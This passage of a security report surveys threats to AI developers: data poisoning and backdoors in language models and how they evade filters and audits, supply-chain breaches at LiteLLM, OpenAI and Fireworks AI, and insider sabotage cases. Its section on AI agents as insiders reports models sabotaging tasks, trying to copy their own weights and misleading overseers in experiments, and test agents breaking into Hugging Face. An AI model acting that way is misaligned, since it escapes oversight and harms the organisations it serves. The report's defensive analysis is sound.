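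The most ambitious aim is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty. A model with one would pursue the attacker's goals in every kind of situation, without waiting for a trigger, and would conceal this from its developer. Draganov and colleagues designed their experiment with this threat in mind, but naming Reagan as a favourite president doesn't amount to pursuing an attacker's goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, but this was not a test result and could quickly go out of date. They also doubt that an outsider could create a loyalty through web pages, because it might require much more precise control over the training.

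### Reported cases

The best-known claim of a real attack concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it in 2025. By their account, Pliny placed text in public GitHub repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their only source is a write-up that Pliny co-authored.

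The attack is plausible but unconfirmed. Confirming it would require showing that the text was in R1's training data and that the same model trained without it would have behaved differently. Outsiders can't check the training data because DeepSeek has not published it, and testing the difference would mean training another model. What Pliny saw could also have happened without poisoning, since a chatbot connected to the web could find the planted text while answering, and a model with weak safeguards might have complied with the same prompt anyway.

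There is much better evidence that people are trying to poison models. Many website owners and artists object to AI companies collecting their work, and some have built tools to resist. Nightshade alters images so that they mislead any model trained on them. People downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. Poison Fountain, a service launched in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Nepenthes traps those programs in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time.

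Zhang and colleagues searched for the output of such tools in Common Crawl. They found 564 different documents from three sites in the archive's collections for the first half of 2026. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. They then searched part of FineWeb, a published training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. The page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

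Poisoned pages can therefore reach a real training set. But Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output, so their study doesn't show whether that output damages a model. Fourteen documents are far fewer than 250, and Poison Fountain's errors vary from page to page instead of repeating one trigger and one response. All three sites belonged to people who made the tools, so the count is weak evidence of how many other websites use them.

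### Filtering the data

The filters that developers have published mostly check whether a document looks like good writing or working code, not whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,003 pieces of Poison Fountain's code and ran them through the filters behind StarCoder2, an open code model. The filters passed 93.6%, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers also examined a sample by hand and found errors in 66.5% of it.

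Poison Fountain's text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the filter, but the strictest set of filters also rejected almost all real technical documentation. Small formatting details could decide whether a page passed. When the researchers rebuilt one maze of nonsense pages, FineWeb's filters accepted 91.9% of the pages, but only 16.4% when the full stops at the ends of paragraphs were removed. Poison from three published attacks that are known to work passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the matching clean text.

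A company could use another AI model to look for errors instead, but Zhang and colleagues had little success with this. They had six language models and three people label the same documents, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The people scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the people's labels.

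Draganov and colleagues gave their defenders even more help, telling an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. In another test, they had a model paraphrase every answer. None of the 11 defences reliably stopped the attack. One defence, a classifier trained on examples of the poison, picked the right category out of five about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The researchers confirmed that an AI judge and a count of unusual words could each stop more conventional poison. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work by Betley and others in which a model learned a backdoor from fine-tuning data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so a filter would have nothing obvious to detect.

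Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it, which may remove some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting eliminated gibberish and similar attacks, but about two thirds of slanted claims kept their meaning.

Even a good filter only raises the number of documents that the attacker has to plant. If 250 poisoned documents must get through and the filter catches a share r, the attacker must plant 250 ÷ (1 − r), which is 2,500 for a filter that catches 90% and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. Filtering is still worthwhile, since 25,000 similar pages are easier to spot than 250. False alarms also matter less here than when a provider looks for distillers among its customers, because developers already discard most of the web. FineWeb's filters kept only 8.7% of the raw pages that Zhang and colleagues tested.

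### Recording where the data came from

A developer that records the source and date of every document can avoid known sources of poison and find related documents if it later discovers a problem. These records could help against Poison Fountain. It writes new text for every request, so a list of known bad texts would soon be useless, but the developer could still use a list of the websites that serve its output.

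Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of a page, trusting pages less if anyone can post on them, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what outsiders have added. They have not tested these measures. Good records don't help much if the attacker publishes on a respectable site that the developer has good reason to trust.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting the finished model with a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. This would reveal that someone had swapped the weights for a poisoned version, but it can't reveal a backdoor introduced during training, because the developer would calculate the checksum from a model that already had the backdoor.

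### Testing the model and inspecting its weights

Ordinary tests reveal almost nothing about a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean ones. The poisoned agents never ran the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts when given the attack prompts without the trigger.

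A company cannot realistically find an unusual trigger by guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. It can do better by testing likely triggers, such as the names of companies and government agencies, which might have found the file-path backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also had AI systems question their poisoned models after training. These audits sometimes detected a problem, but they did worse when the slant depended on a password.

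Inspecting a model's weights could avoid some of the guesswork in searching for prompts that trigger a backdoor. One method trains a classifier on the weights of many clean and poisoned models to tell them apart. Another calculates which words in a prompt would most strongly push the model towards suspicious behaviour, instead of trying every combination. But researchers can measure success only on backdoors planted for the test, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that a method would find one that a capable attacker designed to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne consider both data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

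If a company finds a backdoor, it can train the model on examples that contradict it, as Souly and colleagues did with German. This takes little compute, but the company can test the result only with the triggers it knows. Retraining without the poisoned documents is more thorough, but it takes far more compute and the company must first identify those documents. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs. A check that blocks unknown programs from the internet would work even if nobody had found the trigger.

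## Malware and compromised software suppliers

An attacker can run a program on an AI company's computers by hiding malware in the outside software that the company's staff and automated systems install every day, or by breaking into the firms that supply it. Neither method requires training a backdoor into a model. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, attackers mostly took credentials. At one supplier, Fireworks AI, they also reached customers' datasets and partly trained models.

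### How malicious code gets in

The table lists five common routes from outside. A single attack often uses several of them, and staff can also plant malicious code themselves.

| Route | What enters | What it can reach | Where companies usually stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and password stealers | A message that tricks an employee into giving up a login, or a program that copies saved passwords | Everything the employee can open | At the login, with a physical security key, or on the laptop, with software that blocks unknown programs |
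| Open-source packages | A tampered version of free code that the company's software uses | Files and keys on every machine that installs it | At the download, by accepting only approved versions |
| Model and dataset files | A file that contains commands as well as data | The machine that opens it, and any cloud keys stored there | At loading, by using formats that can't hold commands |
| Build systems | Malware in a tool that assembles, tests or publishes software | Publishing passwords and signing keys, and through them the company's customers | Inside the build system, by keeping those keys away from outside code |
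| Vendors | Often nothing, because the intruder breaks into the vendor instead | The data and keys that the company gave the vendor | Before sharing, by sending less, or afterwards, by cancelling the keys |

Phishing can work even on people who use a second login step. After someone logs in, a website gives their browser a token, a string of characters that keeps them logged in. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who ran a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting text that contained an active token. The token let the criminals into the account without the password or the second login step.

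A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Packages rely on other packages, so a company can run code from people it has never heard of. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a tampered version, and many machines will install it automatically as the latest update.

Developers share models and datasets on sites such as Hugging Face. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands. Python runs these commands when it opens the file, and they can harm the machine even if the weights are good. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

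Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns against downloading models by name alone, because if a model's owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model under it.

A vendor can lose a company's data without any malware touching the company's own machines. In November 2025, attackers used a fraudulent text message to break into Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that they reached a dataset containing the names, approximate locations and browsers of some API customers. OpenAI found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems, and removed the service from its products.

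### Why AI companies are exposed

AI software changes quickly, and developers build much of it from open-source packages. One of the most popular is LiteLLM, which lets a program send requests to hundreds of language models through a single interface. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), it gets about 23 million downloads a week. A machine that runs LiteLLM often holds keys for several AI providers, as well as cloud and database passwords.

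Thieves can sell those keys easily. Criminals run AI models at someone else's expense or resell the access, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Google's researchers found a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. They think the service can profit only by using stolen keys. Help Net Security reports that one of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

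Keys that stay valid for months suit this business. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz followed two stolen keys. Thieves tested each one within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only after four days in one case and seven in the other. The first key then received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (2026) describes an attacker who moved faster after gaining access, starting with a long-term cloud key and making nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

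Coding agents give attackers further openings. They can install packages, often with the programmer's own permissions, and the programmer may never review them. They also handle credentials, which can end up in logs and saved conversations. The malware that attackers put into LiteLLM in October 2026 searched for the login files of four coding tools, including Codex and Claude.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

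On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, which LiteLLM ran in its build system. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes this gave them the credentials to publish its packages. They uploaded the tampered versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the usual release process and leaving the public source code unchanged.

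The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys to other servers, and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. But it also kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. According to Trend Micro (2026), people discovered the attack because of this mistake.

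LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives three hours. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to help produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, says that an intruder could access some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but six days is long enough to copy several terabytes. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", but that description fits Trivy better.

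The letter is about personal information and doesn't mention training data. A legal complaint summarised in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) cites reports that the thieves took 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These total about 4.15 terabytes, close to the "more than 4TB" that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have, so the figures may come from the hackers. Mercor had not confirmed the group's claim when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

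Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began to investigate whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites a Wired report that the thieves may have obtained details of how leading models are trained. This is plausible, because instructions to the people who write training examples can reveal what a developer wants its next model to do and how it grades the answers. A rival could learn from these instructions without the finished dataset. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the thieves took such material. None of these accounts mentions model weights, which Mercor would have little reason to hold.

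Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October, this time through its own release process. The company believes they first broke into an internal copy of LiteLLM that it had left open to the internet. The logs there contained tokens for three engineers' accounts on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attackers used one account to change the release process and start a release, another to give the required approval, and the third to delete the records.

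LiteLLM explains the tokens in the logs by saying it has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include a user's GitHub token in a response. A system that records responses would record the token too.

The tampered version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes. LiteLLM gets 23 million downloads a week, an average of about 240,000 every 104 minutes, though many of those would have been of older versions. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if the user never used LiteLLM.

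### OpenAI and the npm attacks

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, hackers took over the npm account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package. They published two versions of the package that gave them remote access to any computer that installed either one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

An automated process at OpenAI downloaded one of these versions while preparing Mac apps for release. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. With a copy of it, the hackers could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached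 user data or intellectual property.

In May, OpenAI dealt with another attack that came through npm. It was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, named after a worm, or self-copying malware, that spread through the registry in September 2025. The original Shai-Hulud stole the logins of developers who installed an infected package, then automatically used those logins to infect the developers' own packages, which passed it on to more people.

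TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* attributes the new campaign to TeamPCP, the group also linked to the first LiteLLM attack, and says the hackers compromised 84 versions of TanStack, a common JavaScript library. The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' computers and targeted credentials in the code repositories those employees could open. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace those too, including its Mac certificates for the second time in two months.

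Again, OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, which should include its weights and private training data. A company has an interest in playing down its own breach, but OpenAI hired outside investigators and was frank about the cause. After the Axios attack, it had begun to install settings that block newly published packages, but it had not yet installed them on those two computers.

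### Break-ins at AI hosting companies

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom also use it to train models. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Infobae, Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached environment variables in a limited number of accounts, and that the company had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

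On 9 November, Fireworks reported more serious damage than before. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group had stolen account information, billing details and secrets such as access keys. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the intruders in some cases also reached datasets and partly built AI models.

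Fireworks also disclosed a second breach. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and the next day they used that access to run an unauthorised program on them. The attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to UNN, and Greig says the stolen material included datasets. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights.

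This is the only incident of the group in which intruders seem to have reached model weights. It is hard to judge how serious that was, because the reports don't say how many models were involved or whether the thieves copied complete files, and none mentions a frontier developer's main model. Anyone can download the original weights of an open model, so the valuable part would be whatever a customer's fine-tuning had added.

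The stolen access keys also caused trouble for Fireworks' customers. Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) says the attacker used this key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. The records came from people who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says Cursor could use their data for training. The attacker therefore stole at least some potential training data.

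Some of the records contained credentials that let the attacker into several online tools Cursor uses for its business. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The extension tried to give the attacker remote access to each user's computer, but the attempt would have failed on most machines because it needed an administrator's permission.

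Other customers lost personal data. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that the breach exposed AI chat transcripts from the productivity app Notion. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents in October and early November. It found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group.

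In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Unnamed people told Business Standard that the break-in took hours and that a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks.

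### What would have stopped these attacks

A company can pin its packages by listing the exact version of each one, preferably with a checksum. Its machines then do not install new versions until someone updates the list. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and everything it needs, because the image used pinned packages. OpenAI's app-signing process did not pin one of its components, which the company says was part of the root cause of the Axios incident.

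Pinning protects only people who use it consistently. In October, LiteLLM's Docker images were malicious, including the ones labelled "latest" and "main-stable". A company that had pinned the previous version was safe, but one that followed those labels got the malware.

The other setting missing at OpenAI was a minimum age for new packages. If a company refuses anything published in the past day, the registry has time to remove a malicious version before the company installs it. A one-day wait would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks on PyPI, and OpenAI says its updated settings would have blocked the TanStack malware. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions, and it only helps if somebody else notices the malware in time. People noticed the March version of LiteLLM because it crashed their machines, and a more careful attacker might have kept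 it hidden for longer than a day.

Signatures and build records let a company check where a package came from. In March, the attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly, so a check for proof that the official build system had made the package would have rejected them. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since then. Signing offered less protection in October, when the attackers used LiteLLM's own release process, but the build records gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real project, "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names would have caught the extra hyphen, which most people would miss.

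Safe file formats would not have helped against the attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack, because none of those attacks used a model file. They are more relevant to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with a dataset that ran code when the site processed it. A company can refuse to run code that comes with outside files, or run it only on a machine that holds no credentials. Neither precaution helps against data poisoning, since a model with a backdoor loads normally from a safetensors file.

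Short-lived credentials would have reduced the damage in several of these cases. If the two keys Wiz followed had expired after an hour, they would have passed the thieves' first test but stopped working before the heavy use began. The credentials in Cursor's old session records would probably have expired long before anyone stole them. But malware that stays on a machine can keep stealing new credentials as they arrive. A company also has to remove its long-term keys, because an attacker can use one to request temporary credentials, as happened in the case Shivam describes.

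Companies can also limit what each credential allows. The storage area that Cursor shared with Fireworks was read-only, so the thief could copy the session records but not add poisoned examples to them.

An isolated build keeps outside code away from the keys used to publish and sign software. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in an environment without its publishing credentials, the compromised scanner would have had much less to steal. At OpenAI, the process that ran the malicious Axios package had access to the company's signing certificate, and the company escaped partly because of timing. LiteLLM had a new build system with isolated environments by 30 March, but in October the attackers logged in as its engineers and told the system to publish their version, so the engineers' accounts need as much protection as the build system.

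None of these measures would have protected the driver data that Uber had already given to Fireworks. To reduce that exposure, a company has to send its vendors less data and delete what the vendors no longer need. Cursor's shared storage still held records from 2025 when the thief accessed it in October 2026, and Notion deleted its data from Fireworks only after learning of the breach.

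## What insiders can do beyond stealing secrets

The attackers who got into LiteLLM and Fireworks AI needed stolen credentials. An employee already has a login and can use it to copy secrets or to damage a model or its training data. Courts have ruled on two cases of insider damage at Chinese companies in 2024, both much cruder than planting a backdoor.

### How access shortens an attack

An outsider who plants documents on the web has to get them past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken their effect. An employee who prepares fine-tuning data could avoid both problems by adding poisoned examples to a finished dataset just before the last round of training. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that in simple versions of this attack, the trigger appears in the dataset in plain text, which makes the poisoned examples somewhat easier to detect.

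An employee could also weaken the training-data filter so that it lets through pages an accomplice has published. Or they could change the training code to waste computing power or spoil a run. Research code often contains honest mistakes, so colleagues might spend weeks looking for a bug before suspecting sabotage.

Damaging the weights directly is easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne say that a developer would notice weights set to zero or added random noise when comparing the model with earlier saved copies.

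The simplest way to help an outsider is to hand over a login. The helper need not work for the AI developer. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers planting a backdoor in a coding agent, triggered by a rare phrase. The officers' recruits at companies and government agencies that use the agent then put the phrase into their employers' files, where the agent will read it.

### The ByteDance intern

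In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged a large language model at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance confirmed in a statement, quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed him in August and reported him to his university. But it said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

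Online accounts described far more damage. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) quotes a claim, which ByteDance called exaggerated, that the incident affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost millions of dollars. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions a rumour about malware connected with Hugging Face. One commenter said the sabotage had gone on for months and ruined the team's research. Someone circulated a recording about uploading malicious code, but *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that a GitHub page called it a fake the same day. ByteDance had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but none of these reports offers evidence for the larger figures.

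That November, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* describes an internal notice that accused Tian of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and said this had wasted a significant amount of resources. Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to an unnamed source. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* says he allegedly attacked the infrastructure for training large language models, which conflicts with ByteDance's statement that its large models were not involved.

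The court found that Tian had broken his contract. According to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report of a Bloomberg article, it ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his wages. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, says he admitted that this was wrong and described it as an eye for an eye. That remark fits ByteDance's account that he acted on a grievance better than his own explanation that he was helping colleagues.

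It is unclear from reports of the ruling whether the court found that he had both stopped programs and altered their code. The case shows that an intern could disrupt a colleague's work at a large technology company. It is weak evidence of anything more serious, and nobody has shown that he poisoned a model. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into his new company.

### The deletion in Beijing

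The damage is much better established in what 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes as Beijing's first criminal case about damaging an AI model. According to a Hong Kong report, 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In the summer of 2024, his department told staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers and said they would lose permission to use the old one. Wang confirmed that he had seen the messages.

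On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his password, which still worked. He found none of his own department's files, so he tried to list those of the AI games department. When the system was slow to respond, he used the highest administrator rights to delete everything in the folder, then went home.

Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes, including training material collected over several years and its own models for generating 3D objects and images. Copying that much data out at one gigabit per second would have taken more than eight days. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of weights, but they don't slow a deletion.

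Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power and concluded that he wanted to make room for the acquaintance's model. More than a month later, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal in June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

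Neither Wang nor Tian appears to have worked for a foreign government or a competitor. One wanted storage space and the other said he was getting even with someone, so a company that looks only for spies could miss both.

### The same poisoning from outside and inside

Neither case involved a backdoor, so the table can compare outside and inside poisoning only by what each attacker could reach. It also includes an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

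| Step | Outsider publishing on the web | Employee who works on training data | Outsider with that employee's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how the filters work | Has to guess, perhaps from filters that other developers have published | Can read the company's own filters | Can read them too, but has no colleagues to explain them |
| Choosing the stage of training | Mostly limited to pretraining, and to fine-tuning on user feedback | Can choose any stage the job gives access to, including the last | Has the same choice until the company cancels the login |
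| Testing the poison | Can experiment on open models, but sees the real result only after release | Can run examples through the real filters and perhaps train a test model | Can do the same, though unusual experiments may attract attention |
| Avoiding detection | Can publish anonymously from many accounts | Leaves records under their own name, and few others had the same access | Leaves records under the employee's name, but also traces of the device and connection |

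Knowing how the filters work can save an attacker a lot of work. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an outsider who can't test documents against it has to plant 100 times as many as an employee who can.

The employee's disadvantage is the risk of being identified. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, and diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions as the consequences for a foreign state. In the United States, they say, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

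An employee who wants to poison training data can reduce the risk of being caught by dividing the work with an outsider. The employee studies the company's data filters, and the outsider publishes poisoned documents that will pass them. The company's records then show only that the employee read some code, which may be part of the job.

### When an outsider logs in as an employee

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, intelligence officers gain an insider's access without the help of a disloyal employee. They send phishing messages to staff at an AI company, steal the logins of several pretraining engineers, and use the logins to study the data filters. They then fill public code repositories with examples that the filters will accept.

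Because the officers use engineers' credentials, the company's logs would show engineers opening files they were allowed to open. An investigator would need other evidence to find the officers, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or one made while the engineer was on a plane.

The company might record the same operation in three different ways. Its first report might describe a suspected insider. If investigators then found the deceptive messages, the security team would change the entry to credential theft by an outside group. The team that trains the model might know only about the poisoned repositories and record external data poisoning.

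Official definitions don't settle which incidents count as insider attacks. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency could count an engineer who was tricked into giving up a password. Another organisation might count only employees who meant to cause harm. Wang's case is hard to classify for a different reason, because he was a current employee using a login that his department had told him he was no longer entitled to use. Anyone comparing figures for insider attacks has to check whether incidents were classified by the login, the person using it or the person's intent.

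### AI agents with staff access

AI agents can now hold logins too. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat agents with privileged access as potential insiders. In their summary of US government guidance, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can cause harm, intentionally or not.

Researchers say AI models can now pose an insider threat because they have access to sensitive systems and can act against the organisations that use them. Models run on classified American military networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and misled the people overseeing them. The researchers acknowledge that models' behaviour in tests designed to provoke them may not predict their behaviour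 in ordinary use. Most insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

The memo's reasoning about government agencies also applies to AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne note that many of these companies want models to automate AI research, which would give a model with the wrong goals many chances to tamper with its successor's training. They thought current models probably could not do this. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing suggests that at least some of the technical skill already exists.

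However, insider-threat programmes work on people partly because people have motives and something to lose. Investigators look for debts, grudges and threats to relatives, and the prospect of dismissal or prison deters some employees. An AI agent has no debts or family, and no court can try it. The two conditions are also so broad that they cover a faulty backup program with administrator rights, which has authorised access and can destroy data but which few people would call an insider.

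Unlike a backup program, an agent chooses steps that nobody wrote down in advance. Access limits, monitoring and review are therefore useful whatever its motives. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those it will work in, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that contain the damage if those measures fail. Some of them work for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and could gain work from this advice, but the case for limiting an agent's access doesn't depend on trusting them.

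The claim that the risk from AI agents is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. For agents, tests have to replace background checks, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test. There is also no obvious replacement for the threat of punishment. Responsibility has to stay with the people who gave the agent its access, and calling the agent an insider could make it easier for them to avoid blame.

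### Logs, reviewers and separate duties

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs. In practice, a company can more easily make a log tamper-evident, so that changes to it show. One way is to give each entry a short code that depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each log entry has a short code computed from its text and the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. An insider who controls the log could recalculate all of them, so the company has to send the latest code regularly to a separate system that the insider can't change.

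In the Beijing case, the company also needed an alarm for very large deletions, because a log alone doesn't stop them. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, stopping it after an hour would have limited the loss to about 5 terabytes.

A second person can check a change before it takes effect, which works well for a few lines of code but badly for a large dataset. Souly and her colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in a fine-tuning set of 100,000. If a reviewer read 500 of those examples at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example would be:

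1 − (1 − 0.0009)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 36%

The reviewer would also have to recognise a poisoned example. Comparing the dataset with the last approved version and reviewing only the changes is better, because 90 late additions would then be easy to find.

Review also fails if one attacker controls both the submitter's and the reviewer's accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026. Another copy of the same model is a poor reviewer of an AI agent's changes, because both copies may have the same hidden flaw.

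Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete a harmful action alone. The employee who selects training data should not be able to change the filters, and neither that employee nor the engineer who runs the training should be able to edit the logs. A different team can hold the key used to sign each saved copy of the model. Someone who swapped the weights could calculate a new checksum but not produce a valid signature without that key. At the Beijing company, separation of duties would have kept an engineer who worked on dramas from deleting the games department's files.

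These divisions are hardest to enforce against senior managers. Banerjee and Aarne worry that the head of an AI company might make a very capable model secretly loyal to himself or herself. A second signature offers little protection if the boss can fire the signer, so changes that could create such a loyalty need approval from someone outside the boss's control.

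## How likely each threat is

Expert estimates and known incidents suggest that malware and stolen credentials are the threats most likely to succeed against an AI developer. The likelihood of data poisoning and weight theft is much harder to estimate, because a successful attacker has good reason to keep them secret.

### RAND's scores for stealing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines the attacker classes OC1 to OC5, estimates how likely each class would be to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table covers nine of the vectors.

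| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
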